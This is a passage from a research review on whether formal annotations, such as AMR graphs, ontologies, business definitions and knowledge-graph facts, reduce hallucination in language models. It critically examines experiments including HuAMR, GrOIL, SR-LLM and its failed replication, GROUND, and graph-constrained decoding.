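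Lenat had planned for people to enter knowledge only until Cyc had enough to learn the rest by reading, but it never reached that point. Converting ordinary text into CycL remained difficult, so the project kept depending on specialists who knew CycL and could check how a new rule would interact with the old ones. Common sense also has no obvious boundary, and Cyc could fail to answer a question because a single assumption was missing. Outsiders can't say exactly how much Cyc covered, because Cycorp kept most of it private.

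### Language models as annotators

In *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval*, Coppola (2026) argues that formal semantics failed to spread because annotation was expensive, and that language models remove this obstacle. A model drafts the logical forms, a person corrects them, and a formal system reasons with the corrected forms. Eventually the person would no longer be needed, and the formal system would check the model's drafts for consistency.

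Coppola built two parts of such a system. The first is a reasoning program that gave the expected answer in all 44 of its tests. The second is a grammar of 16 rules that turns simple sentences into logic, so that "All men are mortal" becomes

```
always [x:e]: man(theme: x) -> mortal(theme: x)
```

`x:e` means that `x` can be any entity. The grammar produced the correct form for all 33 test sentences. But the sentences were short, such as "Superman flies", each test came with a word list that gave the meaning of every word, and Coppola developed the tests and the rules together. The result shows that the rules work as designed, but it doesn't show that they cover ordinary text. Coppola also tested the two parts separately and never ran the whole system from a document to an answer.

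The evidence about language models comes from separate experiments that Coppola ran in spring 2025 with GPT-4 and related models. One test used 20 sentences like "I saw the man with the telescope", where "with the telescope" could describe either the seeing or the man. GPT-4 resolved 19 correctly, while the Stanford parser, a conventional program, resolved 10.

GPT-4o did much worse when it had to produce a complete grammatical analysis, stating for each word which other word it depends on. It was right for 12.4% of words, compared with 91.3% for the Stanford parser. Coppola concludes that models should resolve ambiguities and leave the exact structure to a grammar.

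Two small open models did equally badly when Kumar and colleagues asked them to write AMR graphs without special training. Qwen3-32B scored 0.12 and Ministral-14B 0.09. None of these tests used any of the strongest models of 2026, so the low scores may be out of date. The scores also show that a model needs training for the format, which is a different problem from understanding the sentence.

Coppola admits that models "hallucinate and produce inconsistent annotations", but argues that they only need to be good enough that correcting their drafts is faster than annotating from scratch. This is plausible, but Coppola did not time either task. Models have had mixed results at finding errors. When GPT-4 judged whether an analysis was correct, it did no better than chance until the prompt pointed to the doubtful phrase, and then it was right 95% of the time. In a separate test on 100 sentences,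 a model that repeatedly criticized and repaired analyses raised accuracy from 76.3% to 84.9%, though about one in nine of its changes was wrong.

The plan to remove the person is harder to defend. Suppose a text says that Jack trusts Jill, and the model writes

```
trust(agent: jill, patient: jack)
```

This is a hallucination, but it is consistent with the rest of the record, so a consistency check would accept it. Coppola says the reasoning program has no mechanism to hallucinate, because every answer comes with a proof and the program returns "unknown" when it can't find one. But it could still prove a false conclusion from this entry. A person could catch the error by tracing the proof back to the entry and comparing the entry with the text.

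### Fifty thousand machine-written graphs

In *HuAMR*, Barta, Hamerlik and colleagues (2025) used a language model as an annotator on a much larger scale. They wanted an AMR parser for Hungarian, which had few annotated sentences. They machine-translated the sentences of AMR 3.0 into Hungarian and kept the human-made graphs. They then trained Llama-3.1-70B on these pairs and had it write graphs for 50,000 sentences from Hungarian news.

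Automatic checks removed 6,189 of the graphs, or about 12%. In some, a verb had arguments that its dictionary entry doesn't allow. In others, an "and" joined fewer than two things, often because the model had failed to finish the graph. These checks cover only form, so a graph in which the cat chases the dog would pass even if the sentence said that the dog chases the cat.

The researchers then trained smaller parsers with and without the machine-written graphs. Adding 40,000 of them gave these Smatch scores, here on a scale of 0 to 100:

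| Parser | Test on human-made graphs | Test on machine-written graphs |
|---|---|---|
| mT5 Large | 72.9 → 72.2 | 69.3 → 76.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 67.4 → 69.6 | 54.4 → 73.0 |

The large gains are on the test whose answers came from the same Llama model that generated the training graphs. A parser can do well on that test by reproducing the model's patterns, including its mistakes. On the human-made graphs, the extra data improved one parser a little and made the other slightly worse.

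In a further experiment, Barta and colleagues found that training on more human-made graphs gave scores about 5 points higher than adding machine-written ones. They attribute the difference to the lower quality of the machine-written graphs. Quality is probably part of the reason, but the comparison also favours the human-made graphs, because they came from the same collection as the test sentences, while the machine-written graphs covered only news.

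### Ontologies from a closed vocabulary

A single false rule can affect many entries in an ontology. Mridul, Talukder and Seneviratne (2026), in *GrOIL*, try to limit what a language model can invent when it builds one. Their system derives an ontology from life insurance contracts, a task known as ontology induction. It works roughly as follows:

1. A program converts each contract into a graph of facts and the people, policies and other things they mention. The later stages use this graph instead of the full contract.
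2. The system collects candidate terms from the graph and groups variants, such as "policy owner" and "owner of the policy". A language model names each group.
3. For each relation, the model chooses which types of thing it can connect. It has to pick from the list of existing terms, and the software prevents any other output.
4. The model arranges the types into a hierarchy and turns conditions in the contracts into formal rules, again choosing from fixed lists.

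The system records the passages and decisions behind each term. The model also rates its confidence in many of its choices, and the system flags the doubtful ones for a person to review.

Mridul and colleagues compared the result with ontologies that language models had written more freely. They used two invented contracts and a set of questions that a good ontology should be able to answer. The scores, with 1 as the maximum, were:

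| Contract | One model | Several models working together | GrOIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivita | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Sentinel | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.77 |

These scores come from running formal queries on each ontology. When a language model instead wrote answers from retrieved parts of the ontology, GrOIL still scored higher on Sentinel, but on Equivita it scored 0.66 and the group of models scored 0.71.

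In a harder test, the task was to decide whether each of ten contracts would cover each of 58 events. GrOIL's ontology gave the right answer in 86.4% of the 580 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8% by reading the contracts directly, while ChatGPT-5.3 scored 72.9% and Gemini-3 65.2%. A hand-built ontology scored 100%, but the benchmark's design guaranteed this. GrOIL was about as accurate as the best model, but its answers are repeatable and a reviewer can trace them to their sources.

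None of these tests measures how many of the ontology's rules are false. A wrong answer could come from a bad rule, a missing fact or a faulty query (ChatGPT-5.5 had rewritten the queries to fit GrOIL's terms). A false rule that no question depended on would not affect the score.

At the stages where it applies, the closed vocabulary prevents the model from hallucinating new terms, but not from choosing the wrong term from the list. The model also has more freedom than "closed vocabulary" suggests. It proposes general types that appear in none of the contracts, such as "Exclusion" as a heading for suicide and war exclusions. That example is sensible, but it comes from the model's parametric knowledge. When the graph seems to have a relation backwards, the model's instructions are to follow what makes sense in insurance. This can correct an extraction error, but it can also replace an unusual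 contract term with the usual one.

Even a rule with good evidence can be false. GrOIL makes "policy owner" a subtype of "person" because the contracts consistently describe policy owners as people, but a company or a trust can also own a life insurance policy. A reviewer could use the record of sources to see where the rule came from, but would need to know about insurance to recognize the mistake.

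Work on medical and biological ontologies supports the same conclusion. *Large Language Models in Bio-Ontology Research* (Manda, 2025) reviews DRAGON-AI, which drafts new terms using existing ontologies and published literature. In its developers' tests on ten ontologies, it placed terms in the hierarchy with high precision. Expert reviewers found its definitions mostly acceptable but slightly worse than those written by people, and the reviewers who knew the field best were better at finding the subtle errors. If drafting becomes easy, the work will still be limited by these specialists' time, as it was in Cyc.

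## Adding semantic and context annotations to a model's input

The simplest way to use an annotation is to put it in the prompt beside the text. For example, a prompt can include an AMR graph with a sentence, or a company's definition of revenue with a question about revenue. A parser produces the graph from the sentence alone, so a careful reader could find everything in the graph in the sentence itself. The definition adds information that the question doesn't contain.

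### AMR graphs in the prompt

Before large language models, AMR had improved programs that translated text, detected paraphrases and extracted events. Researchers had trained those programs to use the graphs. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Role of Semantic Representations*, asked whether the graphs would also help a finished model without further training. They ran a parser on each input and gave the model both the text and the graph, telling it to refer to the graph if that helped. GPT-4 produced these results:

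| Task | Score with text only | Change with AMR | Examples helped | Examples hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase detection | 78.25 | −3.04 | 16.5% | 20.2% |
| Translation | 27.52 | −0.83 | 16.5% | 21.2% |
| Finding logical fallacies | 55.61 | −0.49 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Event extraction | 39.65 | −3.87 | 4.8% | 11.7% |
| Writing database queries | 43.78 | +0.61 | 4.9% | 4.3% |

GPT-3.5 and three older models also did worse with AMR on most tasks. Although the average changes were small, adding the graph altered more than a third of the answers in the first two tasks. If someone could predict which inputs would benefit, they could add graphs only to those. Jin and colleagues trained classifiers to make this prediction, but the best reached an F1 of only 34%, compared with 16% for random guessing.

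Idioms were one reason that adding AMR hurt performance. "Her swan song disappointed her fans" means that her final performance disappointed them, but its AMR graph contains a song and a swan. The graph looks much more like the one for "her bird song" than the one for "her final performance". AMR lowered GPT-4's score by 6.6 and 8.8 points on two sets of paraphrase questions full of slang.

Parser errors seem to explain little of the result. Jin and colleagues found 131 sentences with both a human-made graph and human-labeled names. When GPT-4 had to find the names, human-made graphs changed its score by 0.03 points and parser-made graphs changed it by 1.91, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

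GPT-4 could also read the notation. In 50 paraphrase questions that the researchers checked by hand, it listed the similarities and differences between two graphs with an F1 of 97%. But its final answer agreed with that list only 80% of the time, because it had trouble deciding whether a difference mattered.

Jin and colleagues explain this with an analogy from arithmetic. "388 + 12" is easier to work with than "three hundred eighty-eight plus twelve", provided that the calculator was built for digits. In general, let $g(x)$ be the form in which a system presents an input $x$, let $h$ be the program that produces the answer, and let $\delta$ measure the error against the correct answer $y$. When developers can train $h$ as well, they can look for the form that makes its job simplest. When $h$ is a finished model, they can only choose

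$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(h(g(x)),\, y)\big].$$

A model trained on a lot of ordinary prose and very little AMR may perform best with prose, even if AMR is a tidier notation.

In *Can LLMs Interpret and Leverage Structured Linguistic Representations?*, Raut, Zhu and Pacheco (2025) found one apparent exception when they tested three small models (up to about eight billion parameters). Adding AMR lowered Llama 3.1's score on questions about short passages from 59% to 52%, but it improved its summaries of long conversations, whose similarity to human-written summaries rose from 66% to 76%. The other two models did not show similar gains.

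The improvement appeared when the prompt contained no worked examples. With a few examples, the score ranges with and without AMR overlapped. After further training on the task, Llama scored 75% without AMR and 76% with it. On a test of logical inference between sentences, AMR also raised the score of another model, Phi-3, from 27% to 39% when the prompt had no examples, but not once examples were added. The AMR graph may therefore have helped by indicating what kind of answer to give, which an example does better.

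The measure was also a poor test for hallucination. Raut and colleagues compared the vectors of the two summaries, and Marín's experiments showed that such vectors hardly change when a wrong detail is similar to the correct one.

### Gains from rewording and training

If the notation is the obstacle, one can translate it or train the model to use it. *SR-LLM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; not the team that studied knowledge overshadowing) tested both approaches with AMR, first-order logic and parse trees, which show a sentence's grammatical structure. It mostly reported results averaged over the three.

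A program translated each graph by breaking it into triples and turning every triple into a stock phrase, such as "person is the doer of the action see". GPT-4o mini then rewrote the phrases as natural sentences. On most tasks, models did better with these descriptions than with the raw notation. Compared with the text alone, the descriptions improved Llama 3.1 8B's results on all ten tasks, GPT-3.5's on eight and GPT-4o mini's on four.

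Stronger models gained less. Zhang and colleagues conclude that weaker models benefit more from having the structure made explicit. Another possibility is that the weaker models benefited from a stronger model's interpretation of the text. GPT-4o mini was given the original sentence when it polished the descriptions, and a related model, GPT-4o, had generated many of the graphs. For a fair control, GPT-4o mini could have explained each sentence in its own words, without a graph.

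Zhang and colleagues also found that annotation errors can hurt performance. For each task, they picked out 70 flawed graphs and corrected them. On paraphrase detection, GPT-4o mini scored 68.7 with the text alone, 62.6 with descriptions of the flawed graphs and 70.1 with descriptions of the corrected ones. The 1.4-point gain over text alone is only about one answer out of 70, but the loss from flawed graphs was larger and appeared on every task tested this way. This seems to contradict Jin and colleagues' finding about parser errors, but both findings could hold if most parser errors are minor, since Zhang and colleagues chose graphs they knew to be faulty.

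The larger claim came from training Llama 3.1 8B further on ten tasks, with structure attached to half of the examples. When the prompt also included structure, the trained model scored 81.0 on paraphrase detection, compared with 68.9 for a copy trained and tested on text alone. On SNLI, a test of logical inference, the scores were 54.9 and 35.5. These gains would overturn the earlier conclusion, since they suggest that models only need practice with the notation.

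### An attempt to reproduce the gains

Nguyen, Staiano and Sullivan (2026), in *On the (In)effectiveness of AMR Augmentation for Large Language Models*, repeated the training experiment but could not reproduce the result. They used Llama 3.1 8B and added a second model of the same size, Qwen3 8B. They kept nine of the ten tasks, dropping the one on logical fallacies because its training examples were unavailable. Each remaining task involves one sentence or a pair of sentences.

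They trained every model in two ways, once on all nine tasks together and once on each task separately. For each condition, they tried several values of the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, and chose one. They ran every condition with five random seeds and averaged the scores. The published code for the original experiment was missing and the experiment's description left some settings unspecified, so they matched the original as closely as they could.

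Two models, each trained in two ways on nine tasks, gave 36 comparisons between text alone and text with AMR. Only two differences were statistically significant. Qwen did better without AMR on SNLI, and Llama did better with AMR at writing database queries. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two such results.

In Jin and colleagues' tests, AMR also slightly improved query writing when the models were trained on all the tasks together, by 1.2 points for Llama and 2.7 for Qwen. But the scores varied between seeds by about as much, and both models did slightly worse with AMR when they were trained on query writing alone.

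The original gains seem to have come from weak baselines. This table compares the two studies for Llama 3.1 8B after training on all the tasks together:

| Task | Zhang, text only | Zhang, with structure | Nguyen, text only | Nguyen, with AMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase detection | 68.9 | 81.0 | 93.1 | 92.6 |
| Logical inference (SNLI) | 35.5 | 54.9 | 90.9 | 91.3 |
| Sentiment | 75.6 | 83.7 | 96.2 | 96.5 |
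| Database queries | 41.2 | 48.9 | 57.1 | 58.3 |
| Protein interactions | 78.9 | 81.9 | 72.1 | 71.7 |

SNLI has three possible answers, so a score of 35.5 is close to guessing. BERT, a much smaller model from 2018, reaches about 91%. An eight-billion-parameter model that scores this low after training has almost certainly been trained or scored incorrectly, so adding structure to its input can't show how structure would affect a working model. Nguyen and colleagues blame a faulty set-up but could not identify the fault without the code.

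The researchers considered two objections to their result. One is that the models might not have used the graphs. To make this less likely, the researchers first trained some copies of the models to turn AMR graphs back into sentences. The copies learned to do this nearly as well as a specialized system, but the extra training gave no consistent benefit.

The other objection is that scores above 90 leave little room to improve. The paper therefore added four harder tasks with longer texts: finding who took part in an event, summarizing news, logical inference and reading comprehension. Each graph was placed directly after its sentence. Adding AMR raised the score in three of 16 comparisons, left it unchanged in three and lowered it in ten. The largest gain was 1.5 points and the largest loss 1.9, both in reading comprehension.

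A larger model might make better use of the graphs. In a small trial with Llama 3.1 70B, AMR gave the higher score in nine of 18 comparisons. One task improved by 6.5 points and another got worse by 3.1, but each condition had only one seed, so these results are weak evidence either way. The study also did not test other formats or the effect of training a model on graphs from the start. It is still by far the best evidence available for models of about eight billion parameters trained in the usual way, and it found no benefit.

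### Whether the graph contains anything new to the model

Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the reason. They took 178 sentences with their graphs and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 describe each graph's relations in short sentences. They measured how well a model could predict each description after reading the original sentence, using a quantity called perplexity. For a description with tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and a sentence $S$, it is

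$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(r_i \mid r_1,\dots,r_{i-1}, S)\right).$$

A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Adding the graph to the sentence should lower the perplexity if the graph supplies relations the model had missed.

It did, but so did a list of the graph's labels with every relation removed. For "The dog did not chase the cat", such a list would name the dog, the cat and the chasing without showing which animal did the chasing.

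| Model | Sentence only | With full graph | With labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, without further training | 4.42 | 3.64 | 3.72 |
| Llama, trained with AMR | 3.66 | 3.24 | 3.33 |
| Qwen, without further training | 19.11 | 14.91 | 14.34 |
| Qwen, trained with AMR | 5.07 | 4.29 | 4.37 |

Most of the improvement therefore doesn't come from information about who does what to whom. The descriptions probably reuse words from the labels, which would make the labels easier to predict. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that AMR supplies no relations that the models can't already extract from the text.

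That is slightly too strong, because the full graph beat the list of labels in six of the eight model versions tested, although by very little. Perplexity also averages over every word of every description, which could hide a large benefit in a few ambiguous sentences. But the conclusion fits other evidence. A model that can learn to produce the graph from the sentence has little to gain from receiving it, and Ho (2025), in *Evaluation of Finetuned Large Language Models in Abstract Meaning Representation Parsing*, trained a Llama 3.2 model to produce AMR graphs and found that it scored in the same range as specialized parsers.

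### AMR and false summaries

None of these experiments measured hallucination directly. Most of the tasks require a label or a phrase from the text, and *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, reports that hallucination is less common when a model must choose from a fixed list than when it writes freely. Nguyen and colleagues did test news summaries, but they scored them by how much of the wording matched a human summary. A false summary can score well on this measure. For example, "The cat chased the dog" contains every word of "The dog chased the cat". AMR could in principle make summaries more faithful without changing their scores.

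Researchers have tested AMR more directly as a way to catch false summaries after a model has written them. *FactGraph* (2022) uses graphs to judge whether a summary agrees with its source. It compares AMR with two simpler formats, one that links the words of a sentence by grammar and another that extracts short phrases and relations from it. AMR gave the best results on both measures. *FactGraph* suggests that this is because AMR relates the main concepts to one another, while the grammatical format has a node for every word and the extracted relations vary too much in wording to compare.

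*AMRFact* (2023) uses AMR graphs to make training data. It converts a correct summary into a graph, introduces an error and turns the graph back into a sentence. For example, removing the negation from the graph for "The dog did not chase the cat" produces "The dog chased the cat". After filtering out unsuitable results, it trains a classifier to tell the correct summaries from the altered ones.

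An editor working on the text can delete "not" but would have to rewrite much of a sentence to reverse its roles. A program working on the graph can change one link and record exactly which kind of error it has introduced, which gives the classifier labeled errors to learn from.

Both methods detect hallucinations that a model has already produced, and neither shows that giving a model AMR reduces hallucination. They also depend on parsers, which sometimes drop a negation or reverse a role.

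### Context for "revenue rose 8%"

Suppose a chain of car dealers reports that revenue rose 8%. This is true if revenue means what customers in its western region paid for repairs, which rose from $50 million in the second quarter of last year to $54 million in the second quarter of this year. But manufacturers' payments for warranty repairs there fell from $30 million to $22 million over the same period. If revenue includes both, it fell 5%, from $80 million to $76 million.

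An AMR graph of "revenue rose 8%" would record the rise and the amount, but not the period, the region or the definition of revenue, because the sentence doesn't contain them. Losing such details is a recognized kind of hallucination. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists ten kinds of error in summaries of financial texts, including omitted qualifiers and confusion about when events happened.

Logicians can make the missing conditions explicit by treating a context as a thing that formulas can mention. In a notation associated with the computer scientist John McCarthy,

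$$\text{ist}(c, p)$$

means that statement $p$ is true in context $c$. Let $p$ be "revenue rose 8%", let $c_1$ be the western region's second quarter with customer-paid repairs only, and let $c_2$ be the same region and quarter with warranty work included. Then $\text{ist}(c_1, p)$ is true and $\text{ist}(c_2, p)$ is false, with no contradiction. Cyc's microtheories apply the same idea.

A program may carry a statement from one context to another only if a rule permits it. If revenue rose in every region, for example, then it rose in the company as a whole:

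$$\forall r\;\text{ist}(r, \text{rose}) \rightarrow \text{ist}(\text{company}, \text{rose}).$$

No such rule leads from customer-paid repairs to total repairs, so the program can't make that mistake unless somebody enters a bad rule.

The notation also distinguishes $\text{ist}(c, \neg p)$, which means that $p$ is false in the context, from $\neg\text{ist}(c, p)$, which means only that $p$ doesn't hold there. For example, if the context is a report and $p$ is "revenue fell", a report that denies the fall supports the first formula. If the report never mentions revenue, it supports only the second, and a model that treats the omission as a denial has hallucinated.

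Databases usually store context in a simpler way, by attaching fields to a fact:

```
(western region, revenue growth, 8%)
   period:     second quarter, compared with last year
   definition: customer-paid repairs
```

Wikidata, a free knowledge base related to Wikipedia, calls such fields qualifiers. They are easy to search, but a program that reads only the first line will still return the claim without them. Somebody also has to fill them in for every fact.

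A company can avoid some of that work by approving one formula for a quantity, called a governed definition, and using it for every question about that quantity. In one example, service revenue is the sum of labour and parts on each line of a repair bill, but a line counts only if the repair order is closed, the customer is a retail customer, the line has been posted to the accounts and the dealer is active. A model given only the names of the database columns can't work out these conditions, however good its English is.

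### Business definitions in GROUND

This definition comes from *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026), which tests whether such records help a model answer business questions. The model receives a question in ordinary language and writes a query in SQL, the standard database language. A wrong query can still run and return a plausible number. Pillai calls this a hallucination, and it fits this report's definition of hallucination if the system presents the number as the company's official figure.

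Pillai wrote 100 questions about an invented chain of car dealers. Of these, 82 called for a query, and 18 were ambiguous or unanswerable in a way that called for declining or asking what the user meant. Four systems answered them, all using Claude Opus 4.8:

- **Direct** received only the structure of the database.
- **Retrieval** received descriptions of the tables and columns that seemed relevant.
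- **Definitions** received the approved formulas.
- **GROUND** received the formulas, the permitted ways of joining tables, conventions for dates and unclear terms, and a rule stating which rows the user may see. A program checked each query against these rules and returned it for correction up to three times.

| System | Correct figures | Missing conditions | Violated access rule | Correctly declined or asked |
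|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0% | 78% | 78% | 16 of 18 |
| Retrieval | 0% | 53% | 53% | 13 of 18 |
| Definitions | 50% | 0% | 35% | 16 of 18 |
| GROUND | 95% | 0% | 0% | 17 of 18 |

Opus 4.8 is a strong model, but it scored zero without the definitions. When a manager for the western region asked for last month's service revenue, the direct system added up repairs from every region and left out all four conditions. Its query was a reasonable reading of the question. The score was due far more to missing information than to bad reasoning, and a human analyst with the same materials would also have failed.

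The ability to abstain hardly changed. GROUND handled 17 of the 18 questions correctly, one more than the direct system. Its one error was to reject an undefined term, "margin", instead of asking what the user meant.

Pillai concludes that definitions alone aren't enough and that a system must enforce its rules. The comparison can't establish this, because the definitions system never received the access rule. GROUND answered about 37 more queries correctly than the definitions system, but only nine of the 82 queries went back for correction, so checking can account for at most nine of those extra correct answers. Most of the gain probably came from the extra information in the prompt. A fifth system, with the access rule in its prompt but no checks, would have settled the point.

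The scoring also favours GROUND. The same program checked its queries and counted the errors, and most of the correct answers came from the same set of definitions. To address part of this, Pillai wrote correct queries by hand for 40 questions about real complaints to the US vehicle-safety agency. GROUND answered all of them correctly at first and about 97% in three later runs. The direct system got 65% right and the definitions system 68%. Public data of this kind uses more ordinary terms, which may be why the direct system did much better than on the invented company and why the definitions added so little.

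A harder set of 40 questions about the same data included 16 that asked for quantities with no approved definition, such as an "injury rate". Pillai ran it on four models. In each cell below, the first figure is the average for the direct and retrieval systems, and the second is for GROUND:

| Model | Correct figures | Invented or altered formula | Correctly declined or asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50% → 86% | 55% → 8% | 76% → 86% |
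| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71% → 91% | 59% → 4% | 64% → 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% → 60% | 48% → 1% | 50% → 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32% → 25% | 70% → 4% | 12% → 71% |

This is better evidence about hallucination, because the systems had to recognize that an official answer didn't exist. All four models invented far fewer formulas with GROUND. But GPT-5.2 gave no more correct figures than before, and Llama gave fewer, perhaps because GROUND's instructions were too long for it to use well. Opus also invented a formula for year-over-year change in all three runs. The approved list had no formula for it, and the list of terms to refuse didn't include it.

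Because its prompts were longer, GROUND used about five times as many tokens as the direct system on the first set of questions and took 1.3 times as long.

Unstated context caused three of GROUND's few errors on that set. The questions left out the year, and the answer key used 2025 while GROUND used the current year to date. Both readings were defensible, and Pillai corrected the questions.

### When annotation adds information

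These results suggest that annotation helps when it adds information and doesn't help when it restates the text. The first half of the reasoning is easy to state. Let $S$ be a text, $A$ an annotation and $y$ a possible answer. If a perfect reader could derive $A$ from $S$, then seeing $A$ would not change that reader's estimate of any answer:

$$P(y \mid S, A) = P(y \mid S).$$

AMR meets this condition, apart from parser errors, which can only mislead the model, but the four conditions on service revenue don't. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the profiles of scientists that nearly eliminated errors also added facts to the question, so the same pattern may hold for facts about named entities.

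However, models can miss information in a text, and restating it can help them. More thinking, which adds only the model's own words, cut Claude's errors on the scientist questions by about three-quarters. The explanation for why annotation helps must therefore depend on what a particular model fails to extract for itself, which will change as models improve. This is consistent with the finding that adding AMR descriptions helped Llama 3.1 8B more than it helped GPT-4o mini.

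Another experiment falls between restating the input and adding to it. In *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference*, Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez (2026) gave models relations between words from ConceptNet, a public network of common-sense knowledge. They sorted the relations into those that preserve meaning, such as going from "dog" to the more general "animal", and those that don't, such as going from "animal" to "dog" or from "dog" to "cat". For example, if a premise describes a dog with a ball in its mouth, it follows that an animal has a ball, but not that a cat has one. Putting these relations in the prompt raised accuracy by more than 10% for some models, mostly on cases where the conclusion did not follow.

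The sentence doesn't state that a dog is an animal, so in one sense the annotation adds information, but any current model has surely learned this already. Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez suggest that the relations direct the model's attention to connections it would otherwise miss. If so, an annotation can help without containing anything new to the model. AMR didn't help, although it might have been expected to draw attention to roles and negation in the same way. One difference is that the researchers sorted the word relations by whether a conclusion would follow, so the relations point towards the answer. With AMR, the model has to select which of the many links matter, and GPT-4 failed at that step.

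None of these experiments separates the effect of an annotation's content from the effect of its format. Pillai describes an earlier benchmark in which a short document of business definitions raised the accuracy of three strong models by 17 to 23 points. This supports the value of the information, but a page of ordinary prose might have worked equally well. To find out, researchers would have to give the same model the same definitions in both forms. A similar test could compare formal annotations of a fact's date and source, which GROUND doesn't attach to individual facts, with a sentence such as "this was true in 2015, according to the BBC".

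With the formal version, a program can compare a query with a rule and reject the query if a condition is missing, no matter how well the model reads the rule. On the hard questions, Llama wrote many wrong queries even with GROUND's help, but in three runs none of them left out a required condition or showed users data they weren't allowed to see.

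## Supplying facts from knowledge graphs and ontologies

An approved definition of revenue helps a model calculate an answer, but a knowledge graph can supply the answer itself. The system looks up the relevant triples and puts them in the prompt, so the model only has to read them. In principle, this lets a model use facts that appear too rarely in training text for it to learn, but the system has to find the right triples, and the model can still misuse them.

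### One question through the pipeline

Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Less but Sufficient*, use the question "who did vladimir lenin marry?" and look for the answer in Freebase, a large collaborative knowledge graph. Freebase gives each marriage a record of its own and links it to the partners, so the answer takes two triples:

```
(Vladimir Lenin, spouse_s, marriage record)
(marriage record, spouse, Nadezhda Krupskaya)
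```

Researchers call each relation that a system follows a hop, and this question needs two. A typical system works like this:

1. It links the name in the question to an entity in the graph.
2. It works out which relations the question asks about and writes a query that follows them.
3. It runs the query and retrieves the matching triples. Some systems skip the query and retrieve the triples that seem most relevant to the question.
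4. It puts the triples in the prompt, usually with an instruction on how to use them.
5. The model reads the prompt and answers.

A mistake at any step can lead to a wrong answer, even if every other step works.

Linking can go wrong when names are similar. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) gives the example "Where is the poet Alexander Pope buried?" The linking software misidentified Pope, so the triples for this question were about Alexander von Humboldt, Jenson Button and Alex Salmond, and did not include Pope's burial place.

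Choosing the relations is harder when the question doesn't name them. In *HiddenPathQA* (2026), the question "Which condition could Andrew have due to family history?" requires four hops, through relations such as "father", "medical condition" and "subclass of". The question doesn't mention a father, and the phrase "family history" stands for the whole path. A system may start with "medical condition" and look up Andrew's own illnesses. That query would run and return true triples, but they wouldn't answer the question.

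Jwa and colleagues measured how often this kind of error gets through. Their system finds training questions similar to the new one and tallies the relations used in those questions' reference queries, giving more weight to closer matches. For the Lenin question, the two spouse relations received 89% of the weight, well above the required 60%.

The system was tested on two standard sets of questions written by people: WebQSP, whose questions come from web searches, and CWQ, which contains more complex versions of such questions. When the chosen relations led to an answer in the graph, that answer was right for 81.5% of the WebQSP questions and 62.1% of the CWQ questions. Requiring the query to return exactly one answer raised these figures to 89.8% and 95.9%, but the system could then answer only 17.6% and 4.9% of the questions.

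*Combining LLMs and Knowledge Graphs to Reduce Hallucinations in Biomedical Question Answering* describes a program that checks a model's queries and corrects them where possible. A well-formed query for the wrong relation would be much harder to catch than a malformed one.

Retrieval also fails if the graph is incomplete. To address this, *Constrained Entity Selection under Partial Knowledge for LLM-Based Knowledge Graph QA* (2026) has a language model propose answers, then checks them against the graph. The check has three possible results instead of two, so a missing fact doesn't eliminate a correct answer. This applies the open-world assumption to individual answers. The method still assumes that every fact in the graph is true.

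False facts are difficult to detect using the graph alone. Jwa and colleagues built a check for contradictions, such as one triple that lists two people as parent and child and another that lists them as siblings. It detected 83% to 100% of the contradictions that the researchers inserted. But it works on a triple only if a second path connects the same two entities, and most of the inserted contradictions were designed to have one. In the facts that the system selected for WebQSP and CWQ, only 2.5% of the triples between named entities had a second path, so the check would probably miss an error such as the wrong wife for Lenin in Freebase.

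The last step, in which the model answers from the retrieved facts, often fails. *Reward on Path* (2026) describes a system that generates a path of relations, finds it in the graph and gives the result to a model. Its answers were not fully correct for 30% of WebQSP questions and 46% of CWQ questions. In more than half of these failures, the system had generated the correct path.

### Restricting a model to paths in the graph

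Developers can restrict a model's output to what is in the graph instead of asking the model to follow it. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) does this while the model is generating text. The program first collects every path up to a certain length that starts from an entity in the question. It writes each path as a line of text, splits it into tokens and stores the result in a trie, a tree in which paths that begin the same way share a branch.

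The model then writes a path one token at a time. Let $q$ be the question and $w_1, \dots, w_i$ the tokens of the path so far. The program scores each possible next token with

$$P(w_i \mid q, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}) \times C(w_1, \dots, w_i),$$

where $C$ is 1 if the tokens form the beginning of a stored path and 0 if they don't. A token that would leave the graph therefore has no chance of selection. After "Vladimir Lenin" and the relation `spouse_s`, for example, the model can continue only to a marriage record that the graph links to Lenin.

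Once the path is complete, the model writes a proposed answer without restriction. It does this for several paths at once. A larger model then reads all the paths and proposed answers and writes the final answer, also without restriction. *Decoding on Graphs* (2024) uses a related method that restricts the model within each triple but lets it write freely between triples.

Luo and colleagues report "zero hallucination", by which they mean that the graph fully supports the reasoning paths. This is much narrower than the usual meaning. The method guarantees that every triple in a path is in the graph, but a triple may be false, the path may be irrelevant to the question, and the answer may not follow from the path.

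One of their examples shows the last problem. A path contains two triples, that Alice is married to Bob and that Bob is the father of Charlie. They say one could infer from these that Alice is Charlie's mother, but that conclusion can be false even when both triples are true, for instance if Alice is Bob's second wife.

The survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports that without the restriction, far fewer of the correct answers on CWQ came with a path that was in the graph, but overall accuracy changed little.

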